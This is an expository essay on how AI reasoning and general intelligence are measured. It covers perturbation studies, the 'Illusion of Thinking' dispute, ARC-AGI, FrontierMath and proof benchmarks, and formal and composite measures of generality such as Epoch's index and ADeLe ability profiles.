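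Models that reason at length before answering are much less fragile, though not immune. The two extra clauses that lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by 19 points did not lower o1-preview's. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) took 279 hard competition problems and altered each in two ways, once so that the original method still worked and once so that it didn't. When the original method no longer worked, o1-mini's score fell by about 16 points and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's by about 13. The scores fell partly because the altered problems are harder, but the models also sometimes applied the original method without checking that it still worked.

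In the spring of 2026, two leading models still had a similar problem with unfamiliar puzzle games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that one of their common failures was to mistake a new game for one they knew from training. They scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Later models have scored very differently on the same games.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025 by another group at Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues), tested reasoning models, which are trained to write out long working before they answer. It used four puzzles that could be made harder step by step without changing the rules, and a program checked every move. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg as a stopping place and never putting a larger disc on a smaller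 one. The shortest solution for N discs takes 2^N − 1 moves, which is 31 for five discs and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, pairs of clients and bodyguards share a small boat, and no client may be with someone else's bodyguard unless their own is there. The other two involved jumping checkers and stacking blocks.

Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on the easiest puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on harder ones. Once the puzzles passed a certain size, every model's accuracy fell to zero. Shortly before that point, the reasoning models began to write out less reasoning, although they had plenty of their token allowance left. Giving them the complete procedure for the Tower of Hanoi barely helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could carry out the 31 moves for a five-disc Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly, yet it failed a River Crossing problem that takes only 11. The researchers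 suspected that the model had seen far more examples of the Tower of Hanoi in training. They concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve problems.

Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed the model Claude Opus as co-author. He pointed out that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so the program had marked models as failing for not solving an impossible puzzle. He also argued that the Tower of Hanoi requires so much text that models reached their output limits, and that some had written that they were stopping to save space. When he asked instead for a short program to print the moves for fifteen discs, several models wrote a correct one.

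The point about impossible puzzles is right, but output limits explain less than Lawsen supposed. At about ten tokens per move (a token is a word or a piece of one), ten discs need roughly 10,000 tokens, and the models had up to 64,000. They would not have run out until about thirteen discs, and they had already failed with fewer. Asking for a program doesn't settle the matter either, because a program for the Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook exercise that a model can recall.

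A follow-up by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025), *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested models on modified versions of the two disputed puzzles. Models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when they could work through it in stages. But when the test included only River Crossing problems that have solutions, they easily solved ones with more than a hundred pairs. So the collapse on River Crossing was mostly due to an error in the test, while the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi was partly real.

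To complete the ten-disc puzzle, a model must find the method, apply it a thousand times without error, and write out the moves in the required form. A score of zero doesn't show which step failed. Testers can find out by changing one demand at a time, for instance by accepting a program instead of a list of moves, or by letting the model continue over several replies. They also need to solve every item themselves first. Contradictory claims about whether AI can reason come from tests that demand very different levels of the same abilities, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026).

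### Skill and the efficiency of learning

François Chollet, who devised the ARC puzzles, thinks that most tests measure the wrong thing. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, as distinct from how skilled it is at a given task. A developer can get a system to almost any level of skill at a fixed task by giving it enough training data or built-in rules. A chess program's rating therefore shows how well it plays chess, but not how quickly it could learn another game.

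Chollet gives a formula for this. Leaving out an average over possible training histories, it is

I = average over tasks of [ ω · θ · GD / (P + E) ]

Here θ is the skill level the system has to reach on a task, and ω is how much that task counts. GD, the generalisation difficulty, is how much of the task the system's past experience does not cover. P is the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and E is the relevant experience it gets. Suppose two systems reach the same level on equally unfamiliar tasks, one with 10 units of knowledge and experience combined and the other with 1,000. Under the formula, the first is a hundred times as intelligent.

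Nobody can calculate this number for a real system, because Chollet defines the quantities by the length of the shortest possible computer programs, and no general procedure can find those. The ARC-AGI tests approximate the idea by keeping the bottom of the fraction small. Their puzzles require only very basic concepts, such as objects, counting and symmetry, and each puzzle has its own rule, so practice on one should help little with the next. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of grids, before and after a change, and has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, consists of games with no instructions. The player has to experiment to find out what each action does and what counts as winning.

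| Version | An early score | A later score | Cost of the later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | about 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 90.5% (GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025) | $11.64 per puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 24% (contest winner, 2025) | 91.25% (contest winner, 2026) | at most about $0.42 per puzzle under the contest's budget |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.43% (GPT-5.5, spring 2026) | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | about $19,000 for the full run |

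The table includes cost because of Chollet's definition of intelligence. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots every score against cost, on the view that intelligence includes solving problems with few resources. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored about 88% on ARC-AGI-1 at an estimated $4,500 per puzzle. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored slightly higher for nearly 400 times less. The progress on ARC-AGI-1 came from models that reason at length or adjust themselves to each puzzle as they work on it. Language models that answer without extended reasoning still do poorly.

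The ARC-AGI-2 scores in the table come from an annual contest on private puzzles, with a computing budget of $50 for 120 of them. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the 2025 winner spent about 20 cents per puzzle and that people with no training can solve every puzzle in the set. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in this year's contest, with Yi-Chia Chen in first place. These scores are odd evidence for general intelligence because the contestants built systems specially for these puzzles. A model trained from scratch with only 76 million weights, thousands of times fewer than a leading language model, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, but nobody would expect it to do other work, such as writing a market report. A purpose-built system's score shows that people have found good methods for this kind of puzzle, while the same score from a general model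 would reveal more about the model.

ARC-AGI-3 gives better evidence on that point, because the leading general models play it without special preparation by contestants. The test also counts how many actions a player needs, which is close to Chollet's idea of experience. To set the human baseline, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who finished each level. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra needed fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games.

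Records of the games also show how Astra won. It kept notes in its own shorthand, listing where the objects were, how they affected one another and which moves to make next. In a separate setup that let it run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, added rules for combat and moving guards as it discovered them, and compared its predictions with what happened on screen. A model recalling a stored solution would not need to do any of this, so this behavior is better evidence than the score that Astra worked the games out.

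The score depends heavily on the scaffold. With ARC Prize's standard scaffold, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,098. With a scaffold that also kept the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long histories, it scored 99.9% for $18,817. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an earlier case in which GPT-5.6 Sol, once it could keep its reasoning, completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. By Faisal's account, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the fuller scaffold and 70.3% with the standard one, where Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%.

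Both figures are legitimate. The standard scaffold is the same for every company's model, so it is better for comparing models with each other. The fuller scaffold is arguably better for comparing models with people, because a human player remembers what they were thinking a move ago. As with the Tower of Hanoi, anyone who took the early scores as a measure of reasoning alone would have blamed the model for a limit in the test setup.

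Within a game, Astra has shown human efficiency in Chollet's sense, but his formula also counts the knowledge and experience that a system brings with it. Astra came to the test after training on an enormous amount of text and probably on many games. The people brought a lifetime of experience, but it was very different in kind and amount, and nobody has a common unit for measuring the two. People were also cheaper, earning about $12.78 per game they tried plus $5 for each one they completed. The foundation calls Astra's results a major milestone but says they don't show that it is generally intelligent, because the games are small, follow fixed rules and have definite endings.

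### Problems that no one had solved

The strongest evidence for reasoning comes from mathematics. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes a benchmark of original problems written by expert mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports an early comparison with people, in which eight teams of strong students and subject experts had four and a half hours and internet access to answer 23 of the questions. The model o4-mini beat the average team, but not the teams' combined answers.

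Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the best score at 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new edition that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The change log in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed. Some of the rise from 40% may therefore come from a better answer key, but 94% is still a high score on the remaining problems.

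FrontierMath still has two weaknesses as a test of reasoning. OpenAI paid for the original set and has access to most of it, which makes contamination harder to rule out. The answers must also be easy to grade, so each is a whole number or another definite expression, such as a matrix. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an essay about an earlier generation of models, argues that questions with such answers usually require different skills from writing proofs, which is most of a mathematician's job. A solver can sometimes guess the right number from a pattern without being able to prove it.

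A project called First Proof tests proofs directly. In October 2026 it gave five AI systems ten research problems, 24 hours and no human help. Thirty experts graded the anonymized answers, and wrong answers lost points. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, used on its own, solved seven problems at a cost of $36. A scaffold called ProofCouncil, built around the same model, solved nine for $1,888. A system based on the open-weight model Kimi K3 solved none, so strong mathematical reasoning is not universal among current models.

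All ten problems already had solutions of at most twelve pages. An open problem has no solution to leak, so a system can't solve it by recalling the answer. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Burnham, 2026) describes a benchmark of 68 significant problems from the list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. Each is stated in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and a system has to prove or disprove it within a fixed budget.

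AI has achieved much more outside benchmarks. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing question about networks. In September, an OpenAI system produced a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, which Todd counts as a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Faisal reports that in November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The hypothesis concerns how prime numbers are distributed and had been open since 1859. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), the proof extends to the generalised form of the hypothesis and comes with formalised arguments.

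Hardly anyone expected this so soon. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI would solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty in about 2054. Todd himself had estimated a 7% chance of it happening by the end of 2027. He had thought there might be a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that demand a new insight.

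These results refute the view that language models only recite or match surface patterns. A model may assemble a proof from techniques it learned from other people's papers, but mathematicians do that too, and choosing and combining those techniques to settle a question no one had been able to answer is reasoning in the ordinary sense of the word. The results also show that the weakness in the older experiments, where models subtracted the small kiwis, was real but not a limit on what language models can do.

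### A stated goal and a checkable answer

Each of these successes began with a stated problem, and a correct mathematical proof is correct no matter who checks it. Both features simplify the work in ways that are easy to miss.

A reliable check makes a system's rare successes usable. Suppose a model has a one in a thousand chance of finding a proof on each attempt, and a program can check whether a proof is correct. After 5,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one has worked is 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99%. The program can then pick out the correct proofs, whereas without it someone would have to search 5,000 plausible documents for the handful that are right. Developers can also use the check in training, by generating problems in bulk and rewarding a model whenever its answer passes.

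First Proof's results show that the systems were better at producing valid proofs than at writing them up well, even on the same task. Seven of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions were correct, but the reviewers judged that only four cited earlier work adequately. ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, but a third of its responses got negative average scores for exposition. Unlike validity, which is a definite question, giving proper credit and explaining the main idea where a reader needs it depend on judgement.

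Skill in mathematics also doesn't carry over evenly to other technical work. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Barry and Lee, 2026) combines results from many benchmarks into one index for mathematics and another for software engineering. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 with 167. Programs can check much of the work in both fields, so checking alone can't explain the difference.

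Models have also succeeded on tasks where no program could confirm the answer. In November a history professor reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, with minimal prompting, had taken 22 minutes to identify the maker of an anonymous sketchbook from 1808, and had found a new archival source in the process. A historian can examine that source and decide whether it is convincing. But the professor had supplied the question, which had one right answer.

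The games in ARC-AGI-3 come closest to leaving the goal open, since nobody tells the player what winning means. But each game still has a goal its designers fixed in advance, and it ends when the player reaches that goal. In the report on Polish ovens, nothing on the screen changes when the analyst picks the wrong definition of the market. The client may want to know the size of the market when the real decision is whether to enter it, and a good analyst would notice and ask. Testers can't easily turn that into a benchmark question, because writing the question would give away what the analyst was supposed to notice.

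Designers of reasoning tests have run into the same difficulty. A May 2026 newsletter by Greg Burnham, listed in Epoch AI's *AI in math*, discusses what should replace the classic reasoning benchmarks. Burnham writes that designers must now give up at least one of four things: text-only tasks, short tasks, easy grading, and questions on which human experts still beat AI.

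## Can generality be measured?

To measure generality, or how many different kinds of task a system does well, researchers have to choose the tasks and decide how much each one counts. They have done this in very different ways, and a current model can meet one definition of generality but fall well short of another.

### What different definitions count as evidence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the most sweeping definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). As Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) recount in *On the Measure of a Model*, they condensed some seventy existing definitions into one idea, that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for the intelligence of a system π is

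Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and that gives the system observations and rewards in response to its actions. V is the system's expected total reward in that environment, scaled between 0 and 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so simpler environments count for more. A 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit environment has a weight of about one in a million.

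Suppose there were only three environments, with programs of 2, 3 and 5 bits. A system that earned the full reward in the first and nothing in the others would score 2^−2, or 0.25. A system that earned nothing in the first and the full reward in the other two would score 0.125 + 0.031, or about 0.16, although it mastered twice as many environments. The weights favour simpler environments and keep the total finite when there are infinitely many, but any one environment as complicated as a consultancy would barely affect the total.

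Nobody can compute Υ. Finding the shortest program for an environment would require running all the shorter programs to see what they produce, but some of them never stop, and no general procedure can identify all of those. The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a suitable choice of language can give even a very simple system nearly the highest possible score. The formula states an idea precisely, but it can't be used to determine whether one real model is more general than another.

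Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023) is much closer to something a tester could use. It rates a system's performance separately from its generality, which is either narrow or general (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). An "emerging" system performs about as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better, a "competent" one does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" the 99th, and a "superhuman" one beats everyone. On this scale, the chess program Stockfish was superhuman and narrow, while the ChatGPT of 2023 was general but only emerging.

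Rating skill and generality on separate axes keeps great skill at one thing from being mistaken for breadth. But the paper gives the generality axis only two positions and leaves the list of tasks to a future benchmark. Two testers could therefore agree on every individual result and still disagree about whether a system was competent at enough kinds of task to count as competent overall.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) supplied such a list in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take their tasks from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. The Carroll in the name is John Carroll, who found the general component in hundreds of human studies. An AI can earn up to 10 points in each of ten domains, and 100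 points means AGI.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

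These scores are out of date, but the pattern is still instructive. The total rose thirty points in two years, with gains in every area except speed and memory, apart from a small gain in working memory. Neither model scored any points for long-term memory storage, which a tester might check by introducing the system to someone and asking for the person's name the next day, or by asking how the user's draft novel ended.

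The tests come from human psychology, so a machine's score may not mean what the same score would mean for a person. People also grade much of the test by hand, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may reach different totals. They don't offer the score as a forecast of automation, because it leaves out physical skills and specialised professional know-how.

### What an average hides

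A total of 57 can describe a system that is mediocre at everything or one that is excellent at some things and hopeless at others. The ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, treats them alike. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so one very low score drags down the result. Here are four imaginary systems, with each domain scored out of 100:

| Scores in the ten domains | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
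|---|---|---|
| 81 in all ten | 81 | 81 |
| 90 in nine, 10 in one | 82 | 72 |
| 90 in nine, 1 in one | 81 | 57 |
| 90 in nine, 0 in one | 81 | 0 |

Fourati (2025) argues in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that general intelligence requires competence in every essential domain, so a measure should not let strengths pay for a missing ability. The paper uses a family of averages,

M_p = ((1/n) · Σ s_i^p)^(1/p)

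where the s_i are the domain scores and a lower *p* punishes unevenness more. Setting *p* = 1 gives the arithmetic mean, *p* = −1 gives the harmonic mean, and the geometric mean is the limit as *p* approaches 0. Averaging the results for all *p* from −1 to 1, Fourati gets 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5.

The geometric mean, however, is too sensitive to scores near zero. In the last two rows of the table, going from 1 to 0 in one domain lowers it by 57 points, yet a tester could hardly tell those two systems apart. Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, but only because the calculation replaces the zero for memory with a tiny positive number. With the published domain scores, keeping the zero gives 0%, and replacing it with 1% gives about 39%. Raising GPT-5's memory score from 0 to 30 out of 100 would lift its arithmetic mean from 57 to 60 and its geometric mean from 0 to 54.

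Fourati also notes that the 24% is close to GPT-5 Pro's 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and takes this as support. This is weak support because the 24% is an average over ten domains, while the 18% is the share of puzzles solved, so the two figures are not in the same unit.

Whether a zero in one domain should make the overall score very low depends on the domain. A deaf person might score zero on auditory processing, but that wouldn't mean they lack general intelligence. The case for this is stronger with memory. Reynolds (2025) objects in *From Checklists to Clusters* that under equal weights, a system earns 9 points for being 90% proficient at speed even if it can't retain anything from one session to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar point about their own score. A system with 90 points and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the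 ten domain scores along with the total.

Developers can work around some gaps. A model without lasting memory can keep a long record of its work in its context, and one with unreliable recall can search. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they create an illusion of generality, because the record becomes unwieldy and takes a lot of computation to process once a task needs days or weeks of accumulated information. The worry is reasonable, but people also keep notebooks, and GPT-6 Astra's notes helped it win the ARC-AGI-3 games. A fair test would set work that depends on what happened a month earlier and check whether the model's notes are enough.

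### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Scoring a model on ten domains still requires someone to choose the domains. The research group Epoch AI instead combines existing benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which drew on 41 benchmarks by mid-2026, by Epoch AI's count. Models from different years are hard to compare because they have rarely been tested on the same benchmarks, as old benchmarks saturate and developers stop reporting them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the solution, which uses models tested on both an older and a newer benchmark to work out how much harder the newer one is.

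The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI gives the expected score of a model on a benchmark as

expected score = σ(α(C − D)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. The slope α sets how quickly the score changes around that point.

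Two benchmarks in the index have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08. GPT-5 has an ability of 150, which is 4.6 above the difficulty. On ARC-AGI that gives 0.21 × 4.6 = 0.966, and 1/(1 + e^(−0.966)) is about 0.72, so the formula predicts a score of 72%. The same calculation for other models gives:

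| Model | Ability C | Expected on WeirdML | Expected on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 23% | 4% |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 59% | 72% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 87% | 99.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 91% | 99.8% |

The steep benchmark separates models very well when their ability is close to its difficulty, but it is useless for comparing the two newest models, whose expected scores differ by half a point. Their expected scores on the shallow benchmark differ by four points.

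Epoch AI starts with the known scores and finds the values of C, D and α that fit all the results together. It doesn't use release dates or computing power. It sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set the current record of 174 in November. They also describe a new statistical method that estimates a range of plausible abilities for each model. The method gives GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

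The scores can change after publication. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI put Astra at 166, three points below its November score. Epoch AI estimates all the scores together, so new results for one model can change the scores of others.

Perfect scores are also a problem because the formula reaches 100% only at infinite ability, so Epoch AI replaces them with 99.9%. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, 99.9% corresponds to an ability 33 points above the difficulty, while 99.99% would correspond to 44 points. Other benchmarks dilute the effect on a model's final score, but the choice still matters and is the subject of *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026).

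The index has a more basic limit as a measure of generality, because it gives each model a single number, C. A model with even results can have the same C as a model that is strong in some areas and weak in others. A high score does require some breadth. Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test and notes that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very good in its field.

### One general factor, or several

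A single ability score makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the rest. They do, and Zhu found a single dominant component in their scores. Other studies disagree on the number of factors. A 2026 essay by the ADeLe Team, a Cambridge-led group with its own evaluation method, reviews three of them. David Ilić found one general factor in 2023. That same year, Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Greg Burnham found two in 2025 and named the second "Claudiness", after Anthropic's models.

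Even a clear single factor would not show that models have a single general ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this point about people in 1916. Suppose there are a thousand small, unrelated abilities, and each test draws on a random 78% of them. Any two tests then share many abilities, and this overlap alone makes their scores correlate at about 0.78. With twelve such tests, the main component accounts for (1 + 11 × 0.78)/12, or about 80% of the variance, close to Zhu's 79.4%.

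Developers could produce the same result by training for well-known benchmarks. Companies know which benchmarks buyers and journalists look at, and can collect training material for all of them. If a company works separately on each of ten well-known tests, its next model will improve on all ten, and a factor analysis will show the scores rising together. Epoch AI concedes that its index has this weakness, and sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, optimise for benchmarks more aggressively.

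Developers' targeting of benchmarks can't explain all of the common factor. Larger models trained on more and better data also improve at tasks nobody targeted, and the proofs of open conjectures did not come from practising for a published test. To find out how much of the factor is due to targeting, researchers would need new kinds of task that no developer had prepared for, not just private questions in a familiar format.

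Factor analysis relies on differences between models, so it cannot detect an ability that all of them have or all of them lack. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on long-term memory storage, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider perhaps the most significant bottleneck. A factor analysis of models like these would find no memory factor. The ADeLe Team points out that psychologists have less trouble with factor analysis because the structure of human abilities is stable, whereas the population of AI models changes every few months.

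Models can have only one to three underlying abilities and still have jagged skills, though the ADeLe Team thinks these claims are inconsistent. All models may have roughly the same strengths and weaknesses compared with people, and differ from one another mainly in overall level.

*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, analyzed nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, alongside AI models. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on hard science questions, while many models do the reverse. A single ability score cannot rank people and models correctly on both kinds of test, so the analysis used four scores, which predicted left-out test results much better than one did.

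The four axes were abstract puzzles ("fluid intelligence"), scientific knowledge and reasoning, long agentic tasks, and older question-answering tests. At the end of August 2026, the best models were above every human group on science, about level with a "skilled generalist" on agentic tasks, and probably between average adults and experts on puzzles.

Those placements are fragile. Only 6% of the possible test-taker and benchmark pairs had a score. The axes also varied from run to run until the researchers added assumptions, for instance that a domain expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist at everything. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the best models were still below the average adult on puzzles. No leading model had ever been run on the old question-answering tests that most purely define the fourth axis.

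The model also lets a strong skill make up for a weak one, as an arithmetic mean does. The researchers tried a version that required all the skills at once, but the calculation did not converge.

### A scale without natural units

Epoch AI intends a gain of ten points to be equally impressive anywhere on its scale, whether from 100 to 110 or from 140 to 150. The benchmark scores cannot confirm this, because the spacing comes from the S-shaped curve, on which a rise from 50% to 80% counts the same as a rise from 80% to 94%. A different curve could fit the scores about as well and keep the models in mostly the same order, but change the sizes of the gaps between them.

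The difficulty of a benchmark has no natural unit, since Epoch AI infers it from how well models do. A weightlifter's best lift can be measured in kilograms, which exist independently of weightlifters. Counting correct answers doesn't help much either, because someone who gets six questions out of ten right is not 50% better at mathematics than someone who gets four.

The choice of scale can change how progress looks. When the index came out, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of tasks that METR found agents could complete. The 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 would then be four doublings, or a sixteenfold increase in task length. On a graph of the index, the same progress looks like a modest step along a straight line. Both scales are legitimate, but they can't settle whether GPT-5 was "sixteen times as capable" as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

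Claims about the speed of progress are vulnerable for the same reason. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the best index score accelerated by 90% in April 2024, and that METR's measure sped up by 40% that October. The timing roughly matches the rise of reasoning models, but it would also fit a change in the tests. If benchmark makers began to favour multi-step problems in mathematics and code just as models became good at them, the index could rise faster even if the underlying pace stayed the same. Two measures that both rely on such tasks would speed up together, so their agreement is weaker evidence of faster progress than it seems.

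Test results can still show that one model is better than another across the tests they took, which is what matters for most purchases. But claims about how much better it is, or whether progress is exponential, need a stated unit. Hours of human work and money saved have real units, but they measure the value of a model's output in particular jobs, not its generality.

### Matching abilities to demands

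The ADeLe method starts by rating questions on 18 scales, each for something a question can demand of whoever answers it. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, which *Nature* published in 2026. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, five cover fields of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or above", with a written description and three example questions for every level.

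The same question can get different ratings on different scales. In a well-known test for children, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. This question might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

The scale for volume separates long questions from hard ones. A system is much more likely to fail a question with ten easy additions than a question with one, if all ten must be correct, but the longer question needs no more skill in arithmetic. The ten-disc Tower of Hanoi caused the same confusion between length and difficulty in the dispute over reasoning models.

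Zhou and colleagues had a language model rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on all 18 scales, and compared its ratings with people's. Fifteen models then answered the questions. For each model and scale, the researchers plotted the success rate against the level of demand, and took the model's ability to be roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. A model's 18 results make up its ability profile.

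A profile of a model's abilities can predict a failure. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question requires 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model should fail because its ability on the second scale is only 2, and its surplus on the third scale doesn't make up for that. An average of the four abilities would hide this shortfall.

To make predictions, the researchers trained a small statistical model, the predictor, on each language model's past results and the demand ratings. They measured its accuracy with AUROC, the chance that the predictor gives a random question the language model got right a higher probability of success than a random question it got wrong. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Across the 15 language models, AUROC ranged from 0.775 to 0.882 on new questions from tasks in the predictor's training data, and from 0.732 to 0.851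 on new tasks. For OpenAI's o1, the strongest reasoner in the group, it was 0.809 on new tasks.

The predictor is useful but far from certain. For o1, it would rank about one pair in five in the wrong order. But it did better than predictors trained directly on the text of the questions, especially on unfamiliar tasks, which are the tasks a claim of generality is about.

The profiles also showed that different development methods improve different abilities. Making models larger mostly increased their knowledge, while training them to reason at length improved their logic and, less predictably, their understanding of other minds.

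The same ratings can show that a benchmark is badly labelled. The ADeLe Team compared what 14 benchmarks were supposed to measure with what their questions demanded. SciBench did best, matching on 40% of the scales that were either claimed or measured. Nine of the 14, including two sets of questions from university and law school entrance exams, matched on none.

An ADeLe profile's main advantage over the Epoch index is that it doesn't change when a new model comes out. The ADeLe Team argues that any single score, including Epoch's, leaves out too much to predict success or failure on individual tasks. But people wrote ADeLe's level descriptions, and the step from level 2 to 3 need not equal the step from 3 to 4, so the objection about units applies here too.

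The choice of 18 scales is also debatable. In 2025, the OECD published a different set of AI capability scales, on which experts assign levels by judgement. The ADeLe Team found that the initial choice of scales matters less than checking whether they predict results.

The larger limitation is that the 15 models are old and the questions are short. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since. A profile of the oven report would have to include how likely a system is to notice on Friday that a section is missing, which a rating of a single question doesn't capture.

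### Whether current systems already qualify

In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argue that current AI systems already have general intelligence. A central step in their argument is that generality does not require perfection. People are the standard example of general intelligence, yet everyone makes silly mistakes and knows little about most subjects. Dismissing a model because of one absurd answer therefore holds it to a standard that no person meets.

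This reply works against some definitions. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that scoring 100 on their scale would require mastery of every domain, which is more than a college degree implies. Many graduates would presumably score lower, yet it would be strange to deny that they are generally intelligent.

But this shows only that some failures are acceptable, not that those of current models are. That depends on whether the missing ability is essential, as remembering patients from one day to the next is for a surgeon. People's gaps are mostly in specialised knowledge and skills, and nearly everyone has the basic abilities underneath. Hendrycks and colleagues found the reverse in GPT-5, which got full marks in mathematics and none for remembering what happened the day before. Under their definition, published a few months before the comment, such a gap is a missing part of general intelligence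 rather than an ordinary imperfection.

The case of Henry Molaison, a famous neuroscience patient, makes that answer less secure. After brain surgery in 1953, he could no longer form lasting memories of facts and events. He could still hold a conversation and scored above average on an intelligence test, but he needed care for the rest of his life. It seems wrong to say that he lacked general intelligence or that he could have managed most jobs. If models are like him in this respect, Chen and colleagues could be right about intelligence, and a consultancy would still be right not to let a model work with a client unsupervised.

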